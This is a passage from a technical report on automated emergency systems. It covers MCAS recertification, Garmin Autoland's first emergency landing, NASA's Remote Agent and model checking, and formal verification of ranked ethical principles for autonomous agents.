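Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The new MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each period of high angle of attack, and trimming no longer resets it. It must also stop before the pilot loses the ability to control the aircraft with the column alone. A separate monitor stops erroneous stabilizer commands from the flight computers, and the message that the sensors disagree now works on every aircraft.

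Several of these changes stem from a new requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The new assessment has to show that the aircraft can tolerate a slow response, rather than assume a prompt one as the original did.

The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, but the changes to MCAS itself were fairly small. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that very little had to change to make a false activation harmless. Both sensors could still agree on a wrong value, for example if ice jammed them at similar angles, but MCAS would then make only a single, limited push. The drawback is that MCAS switches itself off when the sensors disagree, and the column may then feel too light near a stall. This trade-off seems easy to accept, since airline pilots rarely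 get into the conditions that MCAS is for.

### How Autoland works

Garmin designed Autoland for small aircraft, many of which fly with one pilot and passengers who could not land the plane. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure, since a pilot without enough oxygen may pass out.

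Autoland chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, remaining fuel and runway length, according to heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. It flies there while broadcasting its intentions on the emergency and airport frequencies. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines, as AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* describes. A pilot can deactivate it and resume flying by hand.

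The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020 for three types of aircraft, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. The magazine counts eight approved models and heise counts eleven. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reports, citing Garmin's website, that the system does not work if the aircraft has mechanical problems, runs out of fuel or has jammed controls. It would not have helped on Flight 1549. Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly a working aircraft, so the landing itself is close to routine automation, and it is harder to decide whether the pilot is incapacitated.

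### The first emergency use

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 pm with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and began broadcasting that there was a "pilot incapacitation" on board.

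Both pilots were conscious. Ryan Barstad, who was flying nearby, told AIN that he heard a pilot, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure in only a couple of calls. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. It landed at 2:19 pm, and nobody went to hospital. ABC News, which had relied on the automated broadcast, later corrected its report that the pilot was incapacitated.

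The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots deliberately left the system engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland was "all-or-nothing", so they could not let it fly the aircraft while they made the radio calls themselves. Leaving it on was a sensible precaution, because a crew cannot be sure of staying conscious after an unexplained loss of cabin pressure.

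A reader's comment below Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* points out that the aircraft stayed at 18,000 feet for ten minutes to cross the mountains, although the ground was lower to the west and northwest, and then took another six minutes to descend to 10,000 feet. The commenter suspects that fear or poor training kept two capable pilots from intervening. This is one person's interpretation, and the pilots' oxygen masks made a quick descent less urgent. The criticism of the route is stronger in the kind of emergency Autoland is meant for, because 16 minutes at those heights could seriously harm pilots who had passed out from lack of oxygen.

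Two days after the landing, the FAA was investigating and the NTSB was gathering information to decide whether to investigate. Most of the public account comes from the operator, which has an interest in defending its crew. Blackhawk, the company that installed the system, called it "operational and proven". One successful landing rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the calculation used earlier for 20 emergencies without a failure.

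### The cost of a false alarm

Even a very reliable system for detecting rare emergencies will often be wrong when it acts. Suppose it detects every real emergency, real emergencies occur at a rate of $r$ per hour, and false alarms occur at a rate of $f$ per hour. The share of activations that are false is then $f/(r+f)$. If a sensor gives a false alarm once in ten million hours, and a real emergency occurs once in twenty million, two-thirds of the activations are false.

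Whether the system should act anyway depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that the emergency is real, $M$ the cost of missing a real one, and $F$ the cost of acting on a false one. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

For the original MCAS, $M$ was small, because without it a pilot near a stall would have had a lighter column but still a stall warning. $F$ turned out to be enormous, so the software should have acted only when it was almost certain. With Autoland, a missed emergency could kill everyone on board, while the false emergency near Denver did little more than close an airport temporarily, so it makes sense for Autoland to act on much weaker evidence.

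The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the crew can see what the system is doing and stop it. The King Air's pilots knew that Autoland was flying and could hear where it was going. MCAS had no indicator of its own. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this while MCAS was active. The pilots' own trim inputs only paused MCAS. The cutout switches stopped it but did not reverse the trim it had already applied, so the Ethiopian crew still had to pull hard on the column after using them. A cancel button is much less useful if the system can leave the aircraft in a state that the pilot cannot easily recover from.

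Autoland's openness also had a drawback, because its broadcasts misinformed the controller about the crew's condition. The controller's response would have been reasonable either way, but the mistake could have mattered at a busier airport or with a second aircraft in trouble. Garmin could reduce this risk by having the system announce that it is landing automatically after a loss of cabin pressure and that the pilots' condition is unknown.

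## Working out a recovery from a model: NASA's Remote Agent

Auto GCAS, MCAS and Autoland each have one response to one kind of emergency. A spacecraft on a mission of several years can fail in far more ways, and nobody can go out and repair it. When it cannot fix a fault itself, it usually enters *safe mode*, in which it shuts down whatever is not vital, keeps its power and radio link working, and waits for instructions from Earth. *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, says that except during critical events, the main purpose of automatic fault protection is to reach a safe state in which the spacecraft can still receive commands.

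Safe mode, like the symptom-based procedures at nuclear plants, does not depend on a diagnosis, so it can cope with faults that nobody anticipated. However, it takes time, which a spacecraft coasting between planets usually has.

During a critical event, a spacecraft may not have time to wait for instructions from Earth. NASA's *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines these events as sequences that must succeed for the mission to achieve its goals. For example, the Cassini probe had to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit around Saturn. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) points out that it had to do this without human help because Saturn would block its contact with Earth. If Cassini had been waiting in safe mode, it would have flown past the planet. For events like this, NASA requires fault protection to try to complete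 the sequence without help from the ground.

Engineers traditionally work out responses to possible faults before a critical event. They cannot cover every combination of faults, so they simplify, for example by assuming that only one thing fails at a time. That assumption becomes less safe the longer a spacecraft operates.

### Planner, executive and Livingstone

Remote Agent was an attempt to have a spacecraft work out its own responses. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL developed it, and it controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, during two runs in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main programs, which all combine general-purpose reasoning methods with models of the particular spacecraft.

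The *planner* receives goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and turns them into a schedule. Its model contains constraints on the schedule. For example, thrusting takes 2,416 watts, and the spacecraft must hold a constant direction while it thrusts. The planner adds tasks until it has met the goals, and backtracks when two constraints clash. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes on Deep Space 1's computer, so the planner could not respond to anything urgent.

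The *executive* turns each task into commands and checks that they work. If a task needs the camera on, the executive monitors the camera and tries to turn it back on if it goes off. When no repair works, the executive abandons the plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that allows for the broken part. Standby can harm a mission almost as much as safe mode. During a comet encounter, for example, the comet would be out of sight before the new plan was ready.

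The executive gets its diagnoses and many of its repairs from the third program, *Livingstone*, which uses *model-based diagnosis*. Livingstone's model lists each component's possible modes, such as "open", "closed" and "stuck closed" for a valve, and describes how the component behaves in each. It also records how the components are connected and how likely each failure is. The descriptions are rough, with values like "flow" and "no flow" instead of exact pressures. When the readings do not match what the model predicts, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes that would explain them.

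### A valve and a sensor

Suppose the executive commands a valve to open so that a thruster will turn the spacecraft. A sensor in the pipe reports that fuel is flowing, but the spacecraft does not turn. For simplicity, assume that only the valve and the sensor can fail, and that the spacecraft turns whenever fuel flows. The valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck closed. The sensor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at "flow" and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at "no flow".

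| Valve | Sensor | Predicted reading | Does the spacecraft turn? | Probability beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Flow | Yes | About 997 in 1,000 |
| Works | Stuck at "flow" | Flow | Yes | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Works | Stuck at "no flow" | No flow | Yes | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Stuck closed | Works | No flow | No | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Stuck closed | Stuck at "flow" | Flow | No | 1 in 1,000,000 |
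| Stuck closed | Stuck at "no flow" | No flow | No | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An engineer writing rules for single faults might specify that no flow reading and no turn means a stuck valve, and that a turn without a flow reading means a broken sensor. Neither rule covers a flow reading without a turn, which only the fifth row of the table predicts. The valve must therefore be stuck closed and the sensor stuck at "flow". Nobody had to list this pair of faults beforehand, because it follows from separate descriptions of the two parts.

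The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{modes} \mid \text{readings}) \propto P(\text{readings} \mid \text{modes}) \times P(\text{modes}).$$

The first factor on the right is 1 if the modes guarantee the observed readings and 0 if they contradict them. It is harder to estimate for a further mode that Livingstone's models give most components, called "unknown", which is compatible with any behaviour. If each part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being in this mode, three more combinations fit the readings, but their total probability is at most about 1 in 50 million. The double fault is therefore at least 98% likely, although it was a one-in-a-million event beforehand. (This assumes that the two parts fail independently.)

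Livingstone does not have to test every row. It first tries the combination in which both parts work, and rejects it because a working valve would have made the spacecraft turn. The same reason rules out every other combination with a working valve, so the search skips the next two rows.

It then uses the same model to find the commands that would achieve the goal with the fewest resources. Sending the "open" command again would use almost none, but in the model that command cannot free a stuck valve, so the search moves on to other thrusters. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) gives a more elaborate example based on Cassini, which had two main engines. If the left one overheats, the spacecraft can switch to the right one by opening ordinary valves and firing two explosive ones. Explosive valves work only once, so the search chooses a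 plan that fires no more of them than necessary.

Williams and Nayak also tested Livingstone on a simulated entry into Saturn orbit with seven failure scenarios. The model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows about $10^{43}$ combinations. Livingstone checked between 4 and 16 of them per diagnosis, and no search for a diagnosis or a repair took much more than six seconds on a workstation. The system also coped with some unanticipated bugs in the simulator.

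### The flight experiment

On 6 May 1999, shortly before the experiment, Deep Space 1 had a fault and went into a safe state. The ground team needed about a week to recover fully, which shows how much time can be lost waiting for the ground even when nothing is urgent. To save time, the team skipped a planned 12-hour trial and went straight to a two-day run.

Remote Agent flew under a form of runtime assurance. The spacecraft's ordinary fault protection stayed on, with slightly less sensitive thresholds, so that Remote Agent had the first chance to fix any problem. If Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault. Ground controllers could also turn it off with a single command.

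The run began on the morning of 17 May. The team immediately became worried because the planner was searching for much longer than it had in a ground test the day before. The spacecraft's list of asteroids to photograph turned out to differ from the copy on the ground, and the plan was correct. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of people who distrust autonomous software.

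The team could not count on real faults occurring, so they fed Remote Agent false readings. In one test, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried several times to turn it off, gave up, and produced a new plan that left the camera on. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* also describes a device that stopped communicating, which Remote Agent fixed with a reset, and a failed sensor, which it distinguished from a failure of the device being measured. In the last test, a thruster valve appeared to be stuck closed. Remote Agent used its model to narrow the fault to a pair of valves, then switched to a control mode that would work whichever of the two was stuck. JPL reports that Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults.

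This is good evidence that the programs worked together in flight, but weak evidence of how they would handle unanticipated faults, because the team had modelled only the subsystems and failures the experiment needed and had rehearsed the scenarios on the ground.

At about 7 am on Tuesday 18 May, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine on schedule. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although everything else on the spacecraft seemed healthy. The ordinary fault protection had not intervened, presumably because a working engine that keeps running is not a fault in itself. The controllers saw no immediate danger, so they used the executive's low-level commands to gather more information before ending the run. By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a *deadlock*, in which two parts of a program each wait for the other.

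Overnight, the team wrote a correction and designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the new run but refused the correction because it had not been tested enough. The deadlock had never appeared on the ground, so they judged it very unlikely to recur, and the team prepared a contingency procedure in case it did. This was probably the right decision, since a rushed change to the executive could have introduced a worse bug. Another deadlock would have ruined only part of an experiment, though one during an orbit insertion might have ended the mission.

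The second run, on Friday 21 May, completed the objectives, but a message about the ion engine went missing, and Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* explains that the experiment did not need Friday's thrusting, because Remote Agent had already started the engine successfully earlier in the week.

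### The error that model checking had already found

Two years before the flight, a separate group at NASA Ames had found almost the same error in another part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they used the SPIN model checker in April and May 1997.

They modelled the executive's *lock table*, which keeps two tasks from making conflicting demands, such as one turning the camera on while another turns it off. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks, and left out nearly everything that did not affect the table. They then checked two properties:

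- Every task releases its locks before it ends.
- If the spacecraft loses a condition that a task has locked, the software eventually stops every task that depends on it.

SPIN explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds and found violations of both properties. The group identified five errors, four of them serious, and all were present in the real program. Building the model had taken 12 person-weeks. The group had not proved that the simplified model preserved every error in the code, so finding no violations would have been much less informative.

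One of them was in a task that checks for new events and goes to sleep if there are none. An event can arrive at three points:

1. Before the check, in which case the task notices it.
2. After the task has gone to sleep, in which case it wakes the task.
3. Between the check and going to sleep, in which case the task misses it.

A model checker tries all three orders, not just the one that happens to occur in a test. The group recommended a *critical section*, which stops other tasks from running after the check and before the task goes to sleep.

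In 1999, another task in the executive had the same gap. It missed an event and went to sleep, while the task that should have sent the next event was waiting for a reply. This had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground. However, 3,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, by the calculation used earlier for emergencies. The timing of tasks also depends on the computer and on what else is running, so the ground tests may not have represented flight conditions.

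The 1997 group had not checked the faulty code because nobody had written it yet. They were also evaluating the method, not approving Remote Agent for flight. Still, someone could have searched new code for the same pattern without building another model, and that might have been enough to find the fault.

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team gave the model-checking group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error over a weekend. Half the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and the other half built a small model of them in Java without being told where the suspected error was. A tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock that had occurred in space.

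The exercise was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both halves recognised the pattern from 1997. People found the likely error, and model checking confirmed it. The Remote Agent team had meanwhile found it within a day without model checking, using data from the spacecraft. The 1997 result is stronger evidence for the method because model checking then revealed errors that nobody was looking for and that the developers thought testing would have missed.

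### A model as the specification

With Remote Agent, engineers specify how the spacecraft works and what it should achieve, and the software derives the response to each fault. This greatly reduces what they have to write, but the response then depends on the model being right. In the valve example, suppose that fuel could also leak out between the sensor and the thruster, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A leak alone would explain the readings, and it would be a hundred times more likely than the double fault. If the engineers leave leaks out of the model, the search will still return the double fault with 98% confidence, and switching to a thruster on the same pipe could waste more fuel.

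The "unknown" mode offers some protection. It lets Livingstone infer that a component has failed in a way nobody foresaw, and the executive can then try to do without it. But because the mode applies to individual components, it helps less when the model omits a connection between them, such as one device overheating another. Livingstone will then look for the fault inside components that work properly. Friday's missing message was a similar case. The software relied on receiving every message, so its estimate of the engine's state could be wrong even though the engine had not failed.

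Errors in the planner's model were hard to find. The team tested the planner on the assumption that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. Different parts of a model could also rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. Remote Agent might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in its two-day run. The team identified 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them, which revealed two more bugs. They estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5% of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes over the two days, and wrote contingency procedures for those failures.

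Engineers can automate some of this checking. Lindsey and Pecheur's *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications* presents Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that systematically explores the situations a Livingstone diagnosis system might face. The reasoning programs stay the same from one mission to the next, so the work of verifying them thoroughly can benefit many missions. Each new spacecraft still needs its own model, which engineers have to validate separately.

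Remote Agent's decisions are unusually easy to explain afterwards. Investigators can rerun a diagnosis with the same model and readings, and see which alternatives Remote Agent ruled out and why. During the flight, Remote Agent also reported its plans, its diagnoses and the messages between its parts. On Friday, the team quickly learned from these records that a message about the engine had been lost somewhere between the spacecraft's ordinary software and Remote Agent. The records did not show why, and Bernard and colleagues had still not found the cause when they wrote their report.

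## Choosing between bad options by ranked principles

Remote Agent could accept any plan that met its goals and constraints, so it could look for the most efficient one. But in some emergencies, every available plan breaks a rule. For example, a drone running out of fuel may have nowhere to land except a field with people in it, a field crossed by power lines, or a public road. For more than a decade, the computer scientists Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis and their colleagues have worked on specifying what a machine should do in such cases and proving that it does so.

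### Beliefs, goals and plans

Their decision program is a rational agent of the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) type. A belief is a statement stored in the program's memory, such as "the brakes have failed", and it may be wrong. A desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal or plan that the program is pursuing. The agent also has a library of plans, as *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, a condition that the agent's beliefs must meet, and a list of steps.

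The agent repeats a cycle:

1. It reads new information from the sensors and updates its beliefs.
2. It finds the plans whose triggers and conditions match.
3. It selects one and adopts it as an intention.
4. It carries out the next step, which may be a command to a controller, a new goal or a change of belief.

Fisher, Dennis and Matt Webster keep this program, the agent, separate from controllers such as the autopilot, which handles continuous quantities like speed and height. The agent receives only yes-or-no statements, such as "fuel is low" or "an aircraft is approaching head-on", so a model checker can try every combination of them. Ten such statements give 1,024 combinations at each step.

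*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. The model checker tries all four combinations of these beliefs. If the programmer had given the path rule priority, three combinations would cause no trouble, but the checker would find that the robot drives on when it believes there is both a path and an obstacle.

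The checker runs the agent's actual program, so nobody has to build a simplified model like the one used to check Remote Agent's executive. It also needs no detailed model of the outside world, because it supplies every combination of incoming beliefs, including some that could never occur, and checks that a property always holds.

One such property comes from the rules of the air, which require two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. In words, whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching head-on, it also believes that its own aircraft is heading to the right. In logic, this is

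$$\Box\,(B\,\text{headOn} \rightarrow B\,\text{directionRight}),$$

where $\Box$ means "always", $B$ means "the agent believes", and the arrow means "implies".

Both halves of the property are about the agent's beliefs, so if the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent can satisfy the property and still collide with it. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this because nobody can model the real world exactly. They also point out that we judge people in much the same way, by whether they made the safest choice they could with the information they had.

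Trying to prove the weaker kind of property can still reveal faults. The group could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, since a broken fuel line might push it off, but they could prove that whenever the satellite's agent believes the satellite is off the path, it forms an intention to return. Some failed proofs exposed bugs. In one, a satellite that received a new destination at the wrong moment could try to go to two places at once.

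### An aircraft with no good options

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to cases that the ordinary rules do not cover. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through three emergencies for an unmanned aircraft, based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

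The agent, called Ethan, starts with ordinary plans, which the researchers assume engineers have already checked against the rules of the air. If no plan applies, or if one has been tried and failed, Ethan requests more from a separate route planner. The planner returns each new plan with a list of the principles it might break. Ethan may break a principle only if it has no better plan.

In the low-fuel emergency, Ethan cannot find a safe landing site, and the planner offers three unsafe ones. Breaking a higher-ranked principle is worse than breaking a lower-ranked one.

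| Principle (rank) | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not collide with people (5) | | Breaks | |
| Do not damage critical infrastructure (4) | Breaks | | Breaks |
| Do not collide with objects on the ground (3) | Breaks | | |
| Do not fly below 500 feet (2) | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| Do not damage own aircraft (1) | Breaks | | |

Ethan compares the worst violations first. Let $n_i(p)$ be the number of principles of rank $i$ that plan $p$ might break. In effect, plan $p$ is better than plan $q$ if

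$$n_k(p) < n_k(q), \quad \text{where } k \text{ is the highest rank at which the two plans differ.}$$

Landing in the field with people is the worst option because only that breaks a principle of rank 5. Landing on the power lines and landing on the road are equally bad at rank 4, but landing on the power lines also breaks a principle of rank 3, so Ethan lands on the road.

In another emergency, an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The planner then gives three options. Turning left breaks only the turn-right rule (rank 2), so Ethan tries that first, but the intruder matches the turn. The other two options, an emergency landing and a return to base, both risk hitting an aircraft (rank 4). The landing also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks the 500-foot rule, so Ethan returns to base.

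In the last case, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It turns left into the runway lights instead of turning right towards a member of staff or continuing towards a manned aircraft that is crossing ahead.

These choices seem sensible, but the ordering is crude because no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a single higher-ranked one. Ethan also checks only whether a plan might break a principle, not how badly or how probably. It treats a field with one person in a far corner the same as a field with a crowd, and ranks both below a road landing that is certain to cut off a town's electricity. ACAS X can make such trade-offs because it multiplies the severity of each harm by its probability, but someone has to put a number on each kind of harm. A ranking requires fewer judgements, so it is easier for people to read and dispute.

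### What the researchers proved

Dennis and colleagues model-checked the intruder scenario. The intruder could appear or disappear at any time, and each plan could succeed or fail, so the checker explored every order in which Ethan might try them. They proved four properties, one for each principle. For example, if Ethan's chosen plan risks hitting an object on the ground ($\varphi_3$), then every plan it has not yet tried risks either that or hitting another aircraft ($\varphi_4$):

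$$\Box\,\big(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_3) \rightarrow B\,\text{othersViolate}(\{\varphi_3, \varphi_4\})\big).$$

Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

The four properties show that Ethan never breaks a principle when an untried plan would break only less serious ones. They do not quite show that it always picks the best plan. If it had chosen the emergency landing, a worse plan than returning to base, it would still have satisfied all four properties, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

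Checking gets harder as the number of options grows. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, reports that verifying four properties in the 2016 study took four days. A later experiment used Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics as test rules for a robot that could intercept a person walking towards danger. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, explain that the checker tried every combination of rankings, where each law could rank either task in a pair as better or rank the two as equal. With three laws, two tasks give $3^3 = 27$ combinations and three tasks give $3^9 = 19{,}683$. Four tasks would give about 387 million, although many would be inconsistent.

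All these proofs are about the choice the agent makes given its beliefs, its ranking and its list of options, any of which could be wrong.

Ethan's beliefs include the planner's list of the principles each plan might break. If the planner reports that a road is empty when it is not, Ethan will apply the ranking correctly but choose the wrong plan. The researchers wrote the planner's answers for the three emergencies by hand, so the experiments did not test whether software could produce accurate ones.

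An error in the ranking can be just as damaging. The abridged program printed in the paper lists the ranks for the brake failure in reverse order, presumably by mistake. An agent that ran it under the paper's convention would continue towards the manned aircraft. Verification would still prove that the agent always picks the least bad plan, because the proof takes the ranking as given.

The list of options may also be incomplete. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) shows that, in its formal setting, a computer can efficiently determine which of two plans is better, but determining whether any better plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists generally expect the worst cases to take an impractically long time. The captain of Flight 1549 had a similar problem. Ranking a runway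 above a river was easy, but he had to work out within seconds which runways he could reach.

### Disagreement about principles

People disagree about how to rank principles, both within and between societies. The brake-failure ranking, for example, is open to dispute because it treats hitting the manned aircraft as worse than hitting the person on the ground, who might be more likely to die. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that cultures differ in what they consider a good decision, but leave the question outside the scope of their certification framework.

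In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) concede that there is no consensus on the nature of morality or on how to decide between competing rules. Without one, they say, this kind of system can at best choose the right outcome most of the time. They also argue that even if everyone agreed, engineers would still have many problems to solve, such as gathering the evidence for an ethical judgement and reasoning about it fast enough.

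With Ethan, people supply the ranking and the agent only applies it, so a different society could supply its own ranking and run the proofs again. This does not settle who should choose the ranking for an aircraft that crosses a border, but if the ranking is written down, people can at least debate its specifics.

The principles can conflict, so Ethan needs a ranking. Each phase of flight has its own ranking, because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but dangerous on the ground. Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft is in only one such context at a time and that its designers know all the contexts. If two contexts overlap, the combined ranking may not cover every pair of principles. For example, if B is worse than A in one ranking and C is worse than A in the other, the combined ranking may not determine whether B or C is worse.

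An unknown context is a more serious problem for unanticipated emergencies. The researchers suggest that the aircraft could query a local software agent about what counts as breaking each principle there. An airport might provide such an agent, but the site of an unexpected disaster probably would not.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes another way to handle disagreement, in which software plans with several moral theories at once. In its example, Hal urgently needs insulin and could take some from Carla's house. The theories include one that counts only Hal's welfare, one that counts only Carla's, one that forbids stealing and one that allows it with compensation. The software looks for the plans that come out best when it weighs the arguments from each theory against each other. This avoids picking a single theory, though someone still has to decide which ones to include.

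### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher argue that people cannot simply approve a list of principles and leave the rest to the proof. They use an example from their own work, a smart home that has to respond to a fire at night.

The home followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology. It permits an action with bad side effects if the good outweighs the bad and the bad is not the means of achieving the good. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on −1, because they use electricity. They expected the home to turn on the lights and tell everyone to leave.

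Instead, the home did not evacuate. At night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. Because the lights had a negative value and were a means to safety, the principle ruled out the whole plan, although its total value was +9. The developers had not fully understood the principle, and at first they could not agree on how to fix the problem. They now lean towards assigning the negative value to the lights' electricity consumption, which is not a means to anything.

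Each entry in the home's specification looked reasonable, so a reviewer might easily have approved it. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the decision procedure. For example, they tried to verify that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening.

The aircraft check covered four landing sites: the three from the low-fuel emergency and an empty field. It went through every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. Such checks can catch a bad ranking, but only in situations that someone has specified.

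Later work has broadened the range of properties that researchers can check. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, use model checking on a system whose actions may be obligatory, permissible or forbidden. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties, with priorities that people can configure, throughout an AI system's development instead of only when the system selects a plan.

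### Answering "why did you do that?"

A rational agent can explain its choices using the same beliefs, goals and plans that produced them. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the usual method, in which the system logs the agent's beliefs, goals and actions, and a program later selects the entries that explain a given action. Such a log would show why the car at the start of the report was speeding.

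The selection matters because a full explanation soon gets long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, and the agent fetches its own staff card. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

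- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

People often have a particular alternative in mind when they ask why an agent did something. Winikoff's method finds the point in the agent's tree of goals and plans where the action taken and the alternative diverge, and leaves out the reasons that apply to both. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the only remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

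An investigator could ask in the same way why Ethan landed on the road instead of in the field. The answer would be that it believed there were people in the field, and that its policy ranked hitting people as worse than damaging infrastructure. These reasons determined the choice, which is not guaranteed when a language model writes the explanation. However, the answer doesn't explain why the agent held its beliefs. If a camera system had mistaken scarecrows for people, the log would record the mistaken belief but not its cause.

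Winikoff also tested explanations on people and found some evidence that they preferred the shorter, contrastive answers, and that these answers increased their trust, their sense of understanding and their confidence that the system was correct. Winikoff was surprised to find no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. These results are a reason not to show passengers every belief and preference in the log. They matter less for accident investigators, who need an accurate record whether or not it makes them trust the system.

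### General rules for unpredicted events

Ethan requires a planner that can identify which principles are at stake. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) propose designing systems with more general ways of reacting. They start from a 2011 photograph of drivers in Japan making U-turns as a tsunami approaches. No driving manual covers this situation, and some of the drivers probably could not see the wave and were copying the cars in front.

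One proposal is to give machines broad rules such as "when sensing danger, get away" and "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers would separately define what counts as danger and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once.

The machine should also be able to investigate. A robot whose route is blocked could gently push the obstacle to find out if it is an empty cardboard box. The machine should also detect when an action keeps failing and stop repeating it. Ethan does this in a simple way by not repeating a plan that has already failed to achieve the current goal. Finally, the machine should be able to ask for help, so its designers have to decide beforehand whom it will contact and what it will tell them.

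These design suggestions come from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, and Marron and colleagues do not test them. Broad rules can also conflict. For example, a car that did not recognise a tsunami might slow down because it could not understand the situation, when it should be getting away. So the rules would probably need a ranking as well, and the machine would still have to recognise kinds of danger it had never encountered.

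### Noticing when certification no longer applies

A more modest aim is for a system to detect that it is leaving the conditions under which a regulator approved it. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, call this *self-certification*. The system checks whether its original approval still applies and takes action if it does not, but it does not approve itself for new conditions.

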